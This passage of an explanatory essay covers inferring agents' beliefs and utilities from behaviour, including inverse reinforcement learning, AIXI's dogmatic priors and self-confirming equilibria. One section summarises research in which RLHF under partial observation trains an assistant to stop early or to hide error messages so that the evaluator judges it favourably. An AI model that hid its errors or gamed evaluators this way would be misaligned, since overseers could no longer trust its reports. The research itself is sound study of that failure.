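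The probability is therefore unique only under the assumption that utility does not depend on the state. The axioms do not establish this. They require the agent to rank payoffs the same way in every state, which an observer can test, but the agent could still care more about the payoffs in some states than in others, and these choices would not reveal it.

### State-dependent utility

Aumann raised the difficulty in a letter to Savage in 1971. His example was a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Money would mean little to him if she died, so he would rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, even if he thought her chances were no better than even. An observer who assumed that he valued money equally in both cases would overestimate how likely he thinks she is to survive.

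One reply, which goes back to Savage, is to describe the consequences more fully. The man's prize is then 100 dollars with his wife alive, and he has no reason to value that the same as 100 dollars without her. But Savage's method requires the agent to compare bets that pay the same prize in different states, and no prize described this way can occur both in the state where she lives and in the state where she dies. The man would have to consider winning 100 dollars with his wife alive in a state where she has died.

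A more modest reply is that the choice of probabilities is a convention. If we only want to predict which bets an agent will accept, we can assume its utility is the same in every state, and we will predict correctly even if the assumption is false. This seems right, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether the agent's beliefs were reasonable. If the hazard is equally likely to be behind either door, the trusting agent has the correct prior and the confident agent does not, but we cannot tell them apart by their bets on the doors.

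The economists Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed adding hypothetical choices in which the agent takes the probabilities of the states as given. For example, the confident agent could be asked to imagine choosing between gaining 10 when the left door is safe and gaining 10 when the right door is safe. It would choose the second, because the gain is worth 25 to it when the right door is safe and 6.25 when the left door is. The observer could then correct for how much the agent cares about each state. But the observer has to trust what the agent says about situations it will never face.

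Jacques Drèze studied agents that can influence which state occurs. Suppose the agents may decide where the hazard goes before they open a door, and walking away is worth 0 in either state. The trusting agent doesn't care where the hazard goes, because it will gain 10 either way. The confident agent will put it on the left. This evidence comes from behaviour rather than talk, but an agent that has no power over the state, and can only watch for signals and pick a door, never provides it.

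### What a sequence of actions can identify

A longer record of behaviour might help separate an agent's beliefs from its utilities, because it shows how the agent responds to new evidence. Economists say that data identify a quantity if, together with the stated assumptions, they leave only one possible value for it. *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chang, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) examines when records of actions and observations identify a POMDP's hidden dynamics and the agent's rewards.

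In their model, the observer and the agent see the same observations, and neither sees the state. The agent also receives a private random bonus or penalty for each action at every step, so it can act differently on two occasions when its beliefs are the same. Under their theorem, the data identify the dynamics and the remaining rewards if the observer already knows:

- the agent's prior over the hidden states;
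- how many hidden states there are;
- the agent's discount factor;
- the probability distribution of the private bonuses;
- the rewards for one reference action.

The model assumes the agent is optimal and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the true dynamics. The theorem also excludes some degenerate dynamics.

The first step of the proof uses only the observations. How often each observation follows an action depends on the prior and the dynamics, and the next observation depends on the updated belief. Chang and colleagues argue that two periods of data are enough to work out the dynamics. This appears to require several known priors. With two hidden states and two possible observations, for example, the dynamics under a single action involve at least six unknown probabilities, but two periods of observations from one prior supply only three independent frequencies. Their simulated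 data avoid the problem because each history has its own randomly chosen starting belief.

The rest of the proof uses the agent's choices. Let $Q(b,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ with belief $b$ and acting optimally afterwards, leaving out the current private bonus. If the bonuses follow a standard bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, the agent's choice probabilities satisfy

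$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid b)}{\pi(a'\mid b)}=Q(b,a)-Q(b,a').$$

So the frequencies of the actions reveal only differences in value. If the observer knows the rewards of the reference action, they can work out its value, and then the values of the other actions. In the two-door problem, walking away for 0 is a natural reference action. The observer then subtracts the expected future value from each $Q(b,a)$ to find the expected reward for that action. This expected reward is an average over hidden states, weighted by the agent's belief, so the observer can find the reward in each state by comparing expected rewards under different beliefs.

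The theorem uses the agent's choices to infer only its rewards, not its beliefs. The observer works out the dynamics from the observations, assumes that the agent knows them too, and calculates what it must have believed. If the doubtful agent's signals were really 85% accurate, the observer would calculate a belief of 0.97 after two agreeing signals, when the agent actually believed 0.845, and would infer the wrong loss.

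Chang and colleagues also show how an observer can manage without knowing the agent's prior. If the hidden state keeps changing in a suitable way, old beliefs matter less and less, and the estimates converge to the true values as the history grows. This does not apply to the two doors because the hazard does not move, so the prior odds multiply the agent's current odds by the same factor however many signals it has heard.

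They tested the method on the replacement of bus engines. An engine's condition is either good or bad, and nobody sees it directly, but the engine's monthly mileage gives some indication of it. In simulated data on 3,000 buses over 100 periods, the method recovered the probabilities to within 0.006 and the costs to within 0.012. Not knowing the prior made almost no difference.

They then applied it to real records for buses with 1975 engines. The log-likelihood was −4,495 for an earlier model, in which the manager responded to mileage alone, and −3,819 for the model with a hidden condition. According to the new estimates, an engine with 300,000 miles cost about $28 a month to maintain if it was in good condition and $120 if it was in bad condition. The hidden condition clearly helps describe these buses. But the likelihood covers monthly mileage as well as decisions to replace engines, so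 the improvement is not good evidence that the manager's beliefs followed Bayes' rule.

### Known rewards and changes of environment

Observers who know an agent's rewards can instead use its choices to infer its beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices. Both groups usually assume that the agent has rational expectations and so knows the true transition probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. One way to avoid this assumption is to find a setting where the agent's aim is obvious.

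Their example is a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. The state is the score within a game, and the action is the direction of the serve. The researchers assume the server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. If a server favours one direction at a certain score, they must think it gives them a better chance of winning the game. The researchers can then infer what servers believe about their own serves, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

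Even then, the observer needs to restrict the possible beliefs. With two directions, a server's choices supply one number at each score, the share of serves in one direction. But the server has two beliefs at each score, one about each serve's chance of winning the point. Anderson and colleagues therefore limit how the probabilities can vary. One might assume, for example, that a given serve is equally likely to win the point at any score. Treating the reward as known is also an assumption, though a reasonable one. If servers avoid some serves because those serves are tiring, an observer using this method will infer that the servers doubt those serves work.

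Seeing an agent in several environments can help too, as it did when the observer changed the gain in the two-door problem. To see why one environment may not be enough, suppose that an agent receives a deposit whenever it enters a state and repays it, with interest to offset discounting, when it leaves. The deposits cancel out, so they never affect its behaviour, and the observer cannot tell whether they are part of its reward. In symbols, the rewards

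$$R(s,a)\quad\text{and}\quad R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,h(s')-h(s)$$

lead to the same behaviour for any function $h$. But if the transition probabilities change and the reward for each state and action does not, the deposits may no longer match the repayments. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues, that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identify the rewards up to a constant.

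*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer who can design environments with any transition probabilities needs only a small number of experiments to remove all but two ambiguities about an agent's rewards. First, adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change the agent's behavior in any environment. Second, the observer can never rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything.

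These results assume that the agent knows how each new environment works. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, a psychologist rearranges a maze to learn what motivates a mouse. If the mouse does not yet know that a wall has moved, it will head for the old passage, and the psychologist may think it wants whatever lies in that direction. When the agent's beliefs are unknown, each new environment adds beliefs to infer as well as choices to infer them from. Changing the payoffs but not the signals works better, provided the agent notices the change.

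### Two attempts to infer beliefs from behaviour

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) calculates how probable different combinations of beliefs and preferences are, rather than looking for a unique answer. Its agents walk around a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. An agent may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open. It may also be prone to temptation, giving a meal $d$ steps away only $1/(1+kd)$ of its value, which can lead it to abandon its plans. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this, while a "sophisticated" one does and may take a detour to avoid temptation. The observer starts with a prior over all these characteristics and updates it by Bayes' rule after seeing the agent's route.

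In one case, the agent takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe instead of one that passes a doughnut shop. The long route passes a noodle shop that is closed. The agent may have wanted to avoid the doughnuts, or it may have wanted noodles, not known the shop was closed, and settled for the cafe. The calculation links the agent's beliefs to its tastes. If the agent was confident that the noodle shop was open, it probably likes noodles very much, since it would otherwise have had no reason to go there. But we can't tell from the route whether it likes noodles if it knew the shop was closed.

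Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of people who saw the same routes. In one experiment, 120 people were told that the agent knew all about the restaurants and had previously preferred the cafe. They rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. In another, 71 people each saw one of two routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For each route, the people and the model had the same three highest-ranked explanations.

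In a third experiment, 50 people saw an agent go to a doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent really preferred the cafe and had given in to temptation. A model without temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. 54% of the people thought the agent preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points, so this result is also consistent with an even split.

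These experiments show that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's, but they don't show that those inferences are correct, because the agents were drawings with no real beliefs to check. When a route had several possible explanations, the model's ranking of them depended partly on its prior over agents, which Evans and colleagues made uniform for convenience. They say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for later work.

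Neuroscientists have tried something similar with animals, using an approach called inverse rational control. They look for the beliefs and goals that would make an animal's behaviour rational, then for traces of those beliefs in its brain. In *Distinct policy identification via model-based belief update*, Alefantis, Li and colleagues (2024) study a monkey that moves between three food boxes and decides when to open them. Coloured patches give it noisy information about whether food is available.

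Computing the monkey's belief by Bayes' rule would be hard in such a complicated setting, so a simulator approximates it. The simulator draws many possible states from the current belief, simulates the monkey's action in each, and gives more weight to the results that fit the new observation. The calculated belief about each box behaves much like a timer whose speed depends on the box's quality. Two or three numbers can summarise the beliefs reasonably well.

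Alefantis and colleagues then look for changes in strategy. They fit several policies at once, each linking beliefs to actions, along with the probability of switching between them. In a test where a simulated agent alternated between monkey-like and random behaviour, the method detected the switches. When they applied it to a real monkey, allowing for three policies, it found changes in strategy over time.

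The calculation of the timer assumes that the monkey had already learned a correct model of the boxes, so the timer doesn't show what the monkey believed. A monkey with a mistaken idea of how quickly a box refills would have a different timer, and some of its apparent changes of strategy might be changes in belief. The method could still help find brain activity that tracks the calculated beliefs, and that activity would be separate evidence that the monkey has them.

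### The cost of a wrong assumption about beliefs

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that any assumption about how people's goals lead to their behaviour will be at least slightly wrong, so it matters whether a small mistake in the assumption can cause a large mistake about the goals. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong assumptions led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and better assumptions reduced those errors.

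In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems. People compare pairs of examples of a system's behaviour, and a learning program infers from their choices what they value. The program usually assumes that these people saw everything that happened. Lang and colleagues examine what goes wrong if they saw only part of it and had to guess the rest.

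In one of their examples, an AI assistant has installed the programming language Python and can now try to install an add-on called NumPy. The attempt succeeds half the time. A success is worth 5 to the evaluator, and a failure is worth −1. The evaluator sees only a log, which by default records failures but not successes, so it looks the same whether the assistant succeeded or never tried. When this default log shows no failure, the evaluator is 90% sure that NumPy is installed. The assistant can also ask for a detailed log, but the evaluator finds this annoying, which reduces the value of a success by 1.

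| What the assistant does after installing Python | True average value | Average value as the evaluator judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 4.5 |
| Tries NumPy with the default log | 2 | 1.75 |
| Tries NumPy with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the learning program is built on the assumption that the evaluator saw everything, it assigns stopping a value of 4.5 and trains the assistant to stop. The evaluator then overestimates the result by 4.5, and the assistant earns 2 less on average than it would by trying. The program's error is to treat the evaluator's belief about NumPy as a preference for assistants that stop. Its arithmetic is correct, and nothing is wrong with the evaluator's goals.

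A program that is given the evaluator's 90% belief can correct this. The evaluator's judgements of other, unambiguous logs show that stopping has no value in itself. The 4.5 must then be 0.9 times the value of a successful installation, which makes that value 5. When Lang and colleagues gave the program this information, it chose to install NumPy with the default log, which is the best policy.

Knowing the evaluator's beliefs is not always enough to work out the rewards. Lang and colleagues prove that the comparisons leave two things about the rewards undetermined: an added constant, and any change that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible log. In another of their examples, the assistant can hide error messages, and a successful installation looks the same either way. The evaluator's choices then reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. A program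 that knows the evaluator's beliefs could still infer that success with hidden errors is very good and ordinary success is poor, and in one test such a program trained the assistant to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues show that, without such ambiguity, a small enough mistake about the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small mistake about the values. In the NumPy example, a program that put the evaluator's belief at 80% instead of 90% would estimate the value of a successful installation at about 5.6 instead of 5, and would still train the assistant to install NumPy.

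## Can a contrived prior make any finite behaviour look rational?

An observer who can choose the reward function can make any policy optimal, as we saw for agents that see the whole state. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that an observer who cannot change the rewards can do almost as much by choosing the agent's prior. For a test of any fixed length, some prior makes whatever the agent did the only rational thing to do.

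### An agent that rules nothing out

Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to maximise discounted reward without knowing which environment it is in. An environment here is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after every history. AIXI starts with a prior over environments, so in effect the whole environment is its hidden state.

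Its prior gives some positive probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, in a fairly loose sense of "simulate". Write $w_\nu$ for the prior probability of environment $\nu$, and $\nu(e\mid a)$ for the probability that $\nu$ produces the observations and rewards $e$ if the agent takes the actions $a$. The weighted average

$$\xi(e\mid a)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e\mid a)$$

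is called a universal mixture, and AIXI is the agent that follows an optimal policy for it. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Theorists use it as an ideal of a Bayesian agent with unlimited computing power and an open mind.

There are many universal mixtures. A common one halves an environment's prior probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that simulates it, but the length of that program depends on the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters for an agent that only makes predictions. If the sequence follows a computable rule, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors, because the agent sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. An agent that acts sees only the consequences of what it does, and Leike and Hutter show that AIXI, which is such an agent, has no comparable guarantee.

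### The dogmatic prior

For any deterministic policy $\pi$ that a computer could follow, and any universal mixture $\xi$ representing the agent's ordinary beliefs, we can define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. From the agent's first deviation onward, the reward is always 0. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell.

A program could simulate $\nu$ by simulating $\xi$ and checking each action against $\pi$, so $\nu$ is one of the environments that AIXI considers anyway. The dogmatic prior just gives it far more weight. For a small positive number $\epsilon$, the new mixture is

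$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory permits, and only their ratio matters here. Every environment still has a positive probability because $\xi$ is part of the mixture, so an agent with this prior is as much an AIXI as any other.

Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ up to now, and its history is $h$. Since $\nu$ copies $\xi$ on this path, both gave the same probability to everything the agent has seen. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $\nu$ is now

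$$\frac{\frac12\,\nu(h)}{\frac12\,\nu(h)+\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\epsilon},$$

which leaves $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ for $\xi$. The history has cancelled out. However long the agent lives and whatever it observes, these two numbers stay the same until it departs from $\pi$.

Let $V$ be the agent's expected future reward, as a discounted average between 0 and 1. If the agent keeps following $\pi$, it expects the same reward under $\nu$ as under $\xi$, so the possibility of hell does not lower the value of following $\pi$. If it deviates, it expects 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its overall expected reward is at most $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, which is less than $\epsilon$. So whenever $V$ for following $\pi$ is above $\epsilon$, the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal one.

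For example, suppose an agent can pull one of two levers at each step. The first pays 0.2 and the second would pay 0.9, but the agent always pulls the first. With $\epsilon=0.1$, it calculates as follows.

| | Ordinary beliefs | Hell after a departure | Agent's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.091 | 0.909 | |
| Keep pulling the first lever | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Switch to the second lever | 0.9 | 0 | 0.082 |

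Switching looks worth less than half as much as staying, so the agent stays, and it will still stay after a million more pulls of the first lever. Its ordinary beliefs may be perfectly accurate. Even if those beliefs made it certain that the second lever gave the maximum reward of 1, switching would look worth only 0.091.

The agent will stay put even with a weaker belief in hell, as long as it thinks the probability of hell is above $1-0.2/0.9$, or about 78%. This threshold falls as the reward from the current policy rises.

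*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a second version of the construction, in which every environment has its own twin. The twin behaves like the original until the agent departs from $\pi$, after which every reward is 0. Most of each environment's prior weight is moved to its twin. The mixture $\xi$ need not be one of the environments, so this version also works for much smaller classes, provided they contain the twins.

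### Any policy, for any finite lifetime

Leike and Hutter obtain a stronger result for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps. For every deterministic policy, some universal mixture makes that policy's actions the only optimal ones after every history that can arise while the agent follows the policy.

The proof only requires a small enough $\epsilon$. There are finitely many histories of up to $m$ steps, and after each of them the expected future reward under the ordinary mixture is positive, because the mixture always assigns some probability to environments that are about to give high reward. The smallest of these expectations is therefore also positive, and the dogmatic prior works with an $\epsilon$ below it. The policy as a whole does not have to be computable, since a table can list everything it does in the first $m$ steps.

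An agent with no fixed lifetime can imitate any computable policy nearly as well. Discounting makes rewards after some distant step negligible, so we can choose $\epsilon$ small enough to make the agent follow the policy until then. Its results will be within any chosen margin of the policy's results in every environment.

In the two-door example, an agent that tossed a coin was incoherent under every prior we considered, but those priors covered only the position of the hazard and the accuracy of the signals. They left out worlds where opening the wrong door now harms the agent later. If we include such worlds, an observer who has seen the coin-tosser open left, left, right and left can say that it believed any other sequence would ruin it.

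The tests for agents with known utility work without restricting priors only if the agent accepts the observer's list of possible consequences. The agent that took a sure payment of 4, for example, was irrational whatever it believed about the state, because the observer knew what every action would pay in every state and that nothing else would follow. In Leike and Hutter's setting, the observer knows that the agent wants reward but not what the agent thinks each action will bring. Similarly, a laboratory subject who suspects that the experimenter will secretly penalise one option is considering a consequence that is missing from the observer's list.

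So no agent can fail a test of bounded length if the observer allows every universal prior. A longer test does not help, because the observer can choose the prior after the test is over. In the lever example, a single prior works for all lengths, since the first lever always yields more than $\epsilon$.

### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter also construct a prior under which all policies are equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Before the first step, someone secretly tosses a fair coin for each of the $m$ steps, and the environment swaps the agent's action for the other one whenever that step's coin came up heads. Whatever the agent does, the action that takes effect is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning about one coin doesn't help the agent predict the next, so it can never gain any influence over its rewards.

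Leike and Hutter turn this into a universal prior by designing a programming language in which every program starts with $m$ bits that serve as the coins. The construction depends on $m$, and it stops working if the agent's lifetime grows while the language stays the same.

This agent cares about reward, unlike a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets, but it believes it has no control. Our definition of coherence bans indifference, which excludes this agent but not one with the dogmatic prior, under which one policy is strictly better than all the others.

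### Rational by its own lights, and unsuccessful

The agent at the levers earns 0.2 per step when it could earn 0.9, but its choices are correct given its beliefs, and most of those beliefs are true. Hutter had already proved that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the correct figure while it follows that policy. The lever agent knows exactly what it will earn and is wrong only about what it would earn if it acted differently.

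In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right. The agent earns a third of the possible reward, whereas guessing at random would earn half. In their POMDP example, an agent with a dogmatic prior can keep going round any loop that gives some reward.

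An agent that cares only about the next reward does learn to predict the sequence. Leike and Hutter explain that such a short-sighted agent is not afraid of hell. More exactly, once it has learned the sequence, it can tell when the dogmatic policy is about to get a bit wrong, and it then has almost nothing to lose by departing from the policy. Short-sightedness would not help at the levers, because the first lever gives a reward of 0.2 on every pull and the feared punishment begins at once.

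These results undermine some standard ways of judging agents too. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its average performance over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi.$$

This average is the policy's value in the mixture $\xi$, so an AIXI that uses the same prior has the highest possible score. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under this prior, although it does not earn the most in every environment.

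The result then depends entirely on the choice of prior. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum possible under the original prior. They construct the dogmatic prior by choosing a computable policy that scores close to that minimum and making the agent dogmatic about it.

One can also keep AIXI the same and change the measure used to score agents. Suppose the measure gives 99.9% of its weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999. With a suitable measure, any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

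Pareto optimality is a standard that needs no prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy does too. Suppose another policy did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must act differently after some shared history. There is an environment that produces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as $\pi$ does and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. This environment is a small POMDP with finitely many states, so considering only simple environments would not make the standard more selective.

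### What a tester can do about it

The theorem about dogmatic priors applies only while the agent expects more than $\epsilon$ from its policy and has never departed from it. A tester can try to break either condition.

One way is to make the current policy less attractive by gradually lowering the payoff of the first lever. If the agent expects each new payoff to last, it will switch when the payoff falls below 0.082. The switching point also reveals how much the agent fears hell, much as changing the gain revealed how reliable the agents at the doors thought the signals were. But an agent with a smaller $\epsilon$ would switch later. If the agent never switches during a finite test, the observer can always suppose that $\epsilon$ was too small for it to do so, even if the payoff fell to zero.

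Forcing the agent to depart works better. Suppose the tester makes the agent pull the second lever. Under $\nu$, every reward is now 0 whatever the agent does, so the possibility of hell no longer favours one action over another, and the agent chooses according to its ordinary beliefs. If the lever in fact gives a reward of 0.9, the agent also learns that $\nu$ was false, because $\nu$ gave that reward a probability of zero. One forced pull is therefore enough to stop $\nu$ from affecting this agent's choices. Leike describes a more general result of Hutter's, that a Bayesian agent learns enough to act well if another policy explores for it, provided that the class of environments makes it possible to learn this from the resulting history.

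A demonstration does much less. If the tester pulls the second lever while the agent watches, the agent sees a payment of 0.9. This may raise its estimate of what the lever pays in ordinary worlds, but the probability of hell stays at 0.909, because $\nu$ copies $\xi$ in everything the agent observes while it keeps to its policy, including what happens to other people. Telling the agent that the lever is safe fails for the same reason. Both would help an agent whose prior connected what happens to others with what would happen to itself, as most people's beliefs do.

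Even forcing an action cannot rule out every contrived prior. Suppose the tester forces the agent to pull the second lever at step ten, the lever gives a reward of 0.9, and the agent goes straight back to the first lever. This behaviour is inconsistent with the original dogmatic prior, but consistent with a dogmatic prior for the policy "pull the second lever at step ten and the first lever at all other times". That explanation is absurd because it implies that the agent would have pulled the second lever at step ten without being forced, yet it fits the record of actions and rewards. A tester who writes down the suspected prior beforehand can refute it, but one who allows any prior afterwards cannot refute them all and needs some other reason to reject the absurd ones, such as a requirement that priors be simple.

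Forcing an agent to depart from its usual behaviour may also be a bad idea. An electrician who never touches a live wire behaves just like someone with a dogmatic prior that wires are dangerous, so ordinary evidence can't tell them apart. The experiment that would distinguish them is dangerous exactly when the fear is justified.

### Wrong beliefs that arise without contrivance

Nobody is likely to have the dogmatic prior exactly as Leike and Hutter define it, but economists had described a milder form of the same problem long before. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) consider players in a game who each choose the best strategy given their beliefs about the others. Their beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play, but may be wrong about what would happen in situations that play never reaches. If the players repeat the game, they never see anything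 that contradicts their beliefs.

Fudenberg and Levine's *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009) illustrates this with a government that chooses between high and low inflation. The government values low unemployment at 2 and low inflation at 1. Unemployment would be low either way, but the government believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment. It therefore keeps inflation high and sees low unemployment, which seems to confirm its policy.

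They distinguish between knowing losses, which players could recognise from what they have seen, and unknowing losses, which they could discover only by trying something else. The agent at the levers has an unknowing loss of 0.7 per step and no knowing loss.

Unknowing losses seem to be large in some experiments with people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Responders who refuse a stingy offer lose money knowingly. Proposers lose money unknowingly if a different offer would have earned them more on average, because they cannot learn this from the responses to the offers they made. Fudenberg and Levine report that the proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the responders' knowing losses. This comparison assumes that proposers wanted only money. Some may have been generous, in which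 case they gave up part of that money by choice.

Patient people have a reason to test their beliefs because they put more weight on later gains. Fudenberg and Levine simulate a decision maker who has a familiar option worth 0 and a new one that pays either 1 or −1 each time. The decision maker expects the new option to average −0.2, but its true average is 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.5, they never try it. With a discount factor of 0.9, they choose it 51% of the time, with later periods counted less according to the discount factor. If they initially expect −0.5 and the true average is 0.5, they never try it at either discount factor.

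Patience does not help against the dogmatic prior, because the feared punishment lasts forever. Suppose the lever agent had a less drastic fear. It is still 91% sure that the second lever pays nothing, but it thinks it could go back to the first lever afterwards. If one pull would settle the question, trying the second lever and then using the better one is worth

$$0.091\times 0.9+0.909\times\gamma\times 0.2,$$

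which is more than 0.2 if the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.65. A moderately patient agent would try the lever. It has the same probabilities as the dogmatic agent, and differs only in thinking that it could recover from a mistake.

Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, examine which false beliefs survive among patient people who can recover. Suppose a society teaches its children that lightning strikes criminals. Patient young people will commit a few crimes to find out, and the belief will collapse. (In the model, someone who is punished loses a fixed amount and goes on playing.)

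The Code of Hammurabi relied on a more durable belief. Under its second law, an accused man had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house, but if he survived, the accuser was put to death. This deters false accusations if people believe that the river spares the innocent. To test that belief, someone would have to make a false accusation, and in the model accusers can act only after a crime. If crimes are rare, an accuser who learned the truth would seldom have a chance to use it, so the test is not worth the risk. Fudenberg and Levine conclude that false beliefs about situations reached only after two or more departures from normal behaviour can last, even when people are patient and update by Bayes' rule.

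A tester who checks only what an agent believes about single departures may therefore miss the most persistent errors.

### Adding exploration

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the dogmatic prior as a notable reason why AIXI may never learn to act optimally, and recommends adding exploration, so that the agent itself sometimes departs from the policy the prior favours.

Some such addition is necessary even with a reasonable prior. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI fails to become optimal in some computable environments whatever universal prior it has. Leike explains the proof with an agent that can either earn ½ at every step or give this up for a long stretch to explore. If exploring keeps yielding nothing, the agent eventually settles for ½ and stops exploring. But another environment is identical up to that point, and exploring later there leads to a reward of 1.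 In that environment, the agent never discovers the higher reward and falls short by ½ forever.

One remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Leike proves that the agent's expected shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero in every environment in the class. With the dogmatic prior above, each draw by the lever agent has a 1 in 11 chance of producing an ordinary environment. If the second lever is better in every ordinary environment, the agent has a 61% chance of trying it within ten draws and a 99% chance within fifty.

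A simpler method is to act at random now and then. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, design an agent that predicts its future rewards directly, without a model of the environment, and takes a random action with a small fixed probability. They prove that its shortfall eventually stays below any chosen margin if its parameters suit that margin and its initial hypotheses include the true one. They cite an earlier theorem that no deterministic policy can do this for margins below ¼. If the lever agent acted at random 2% of the time, it would try the second lever after about 100 steps on average. It would also keep pulling the wrong lever 1% of the time after learning which one was better, reducing its average reward by 0.007 per step.

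Exploration makes an agent's long-run success independent of its prior, but it also makes the agent less coherent. The dogmatic agent that tries the second lever believes it is taking a 91% chance of permanent ruin for a modest gain. An observer who knew its prior and its rewards would have to call that choice irrational, even though it saves the agent from pulling the wrong lever for the rest of its life.

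In other worlds the fear would be correct. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, an earlier exploring agent, must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The usual standard for long-run success does not penalise this, because it compares the agent only with the best it could still do. An agent stuck in an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal if it does as well as it can there. Leike shows that, averaged over a long life, Thompson sampling also does nearly as well per step as the policy that would have been best from the start, but only if the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes and the discounting meets some mild conditions.

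None of these guarantees comes with a useful bound on how long it takes to hold in general environments. If the lever agent's $\epsilon$ were 0.001 instead of 0.1, Thompson sampling would give it only a 5% chance of trying the second lever within fifty draws. A tester who stopped there would most likely have seen the agent pull only the first lever.

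## Does demanding simple beliefs and goals exclude contrived explanations?

A dogmatic prior makes a behaviour optimal by containing a copy of it and predicting punishment for any deviation. A natural objection is that such a prior explains nothing, because apart from the punishment it only repeats the recorded behaviour. One remedy is to require that an explanation's beliefs and goals be much simpler than the behaviour they explain.

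### Counting the bits

The usual measure of simplicity is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity. The description length $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A sequence of 1,000 zeros has a short description, but most sequences of 1,000 binary actions do not. There are $2^{1000}$ such sequences and fewer than $2^{990}$ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a description shorter than 990 bits.

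Suppose an explanation consists of a prior (including a model of the world) and a utility function. A fixed program can work out the optimal actions from these, so

$$K(\text{behaviour})\le K(\text{prior})+K(\text{utility})+c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the fixed program. A typical sequence of 1,000 actions therefore has no short explanation of any kind. Leike and Hutter calculate that a dogmatic prior for a policy $\pi$ takes about $K(\pi)$ more bits to describe than the ordinary prior it is built from. For an arbitrary sequence that is about 1,000 bits, which is no better than listing the actions.

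An agent might instead face the two doors 1,000 times, with the hazard placed afresh each time, and either open the favoured door or walk away. Its record may look just as irregular to someone who cannot see the signals. But given the signals, a program that starts from even odds, an accuracy of 0.85, a gain of 10 and a loss of 100 can reproduce every choice. If that program takes 200 bits, an observer who halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit would consider it $2^{800}$ times as likely as a 1,000-bit explanation.

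The method also works when the agent makes occasional mistakes. If the agent departs from the optimal choice on 30 of the 1,000 occasions, listing those occasions takes about 190 bits, so the explanation and the list together are still much shorter than the record.

However, the rule "open the favoured door after a lead of two" is even shorter, and it mentions neither beliefs nor goals. The inequality above implies that the shortest description of any behaviour is never much longer than its shortest explanation in terms of beliefs and goals, so brevity alone gives little reason to prefer the explanation.

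### The choice of language

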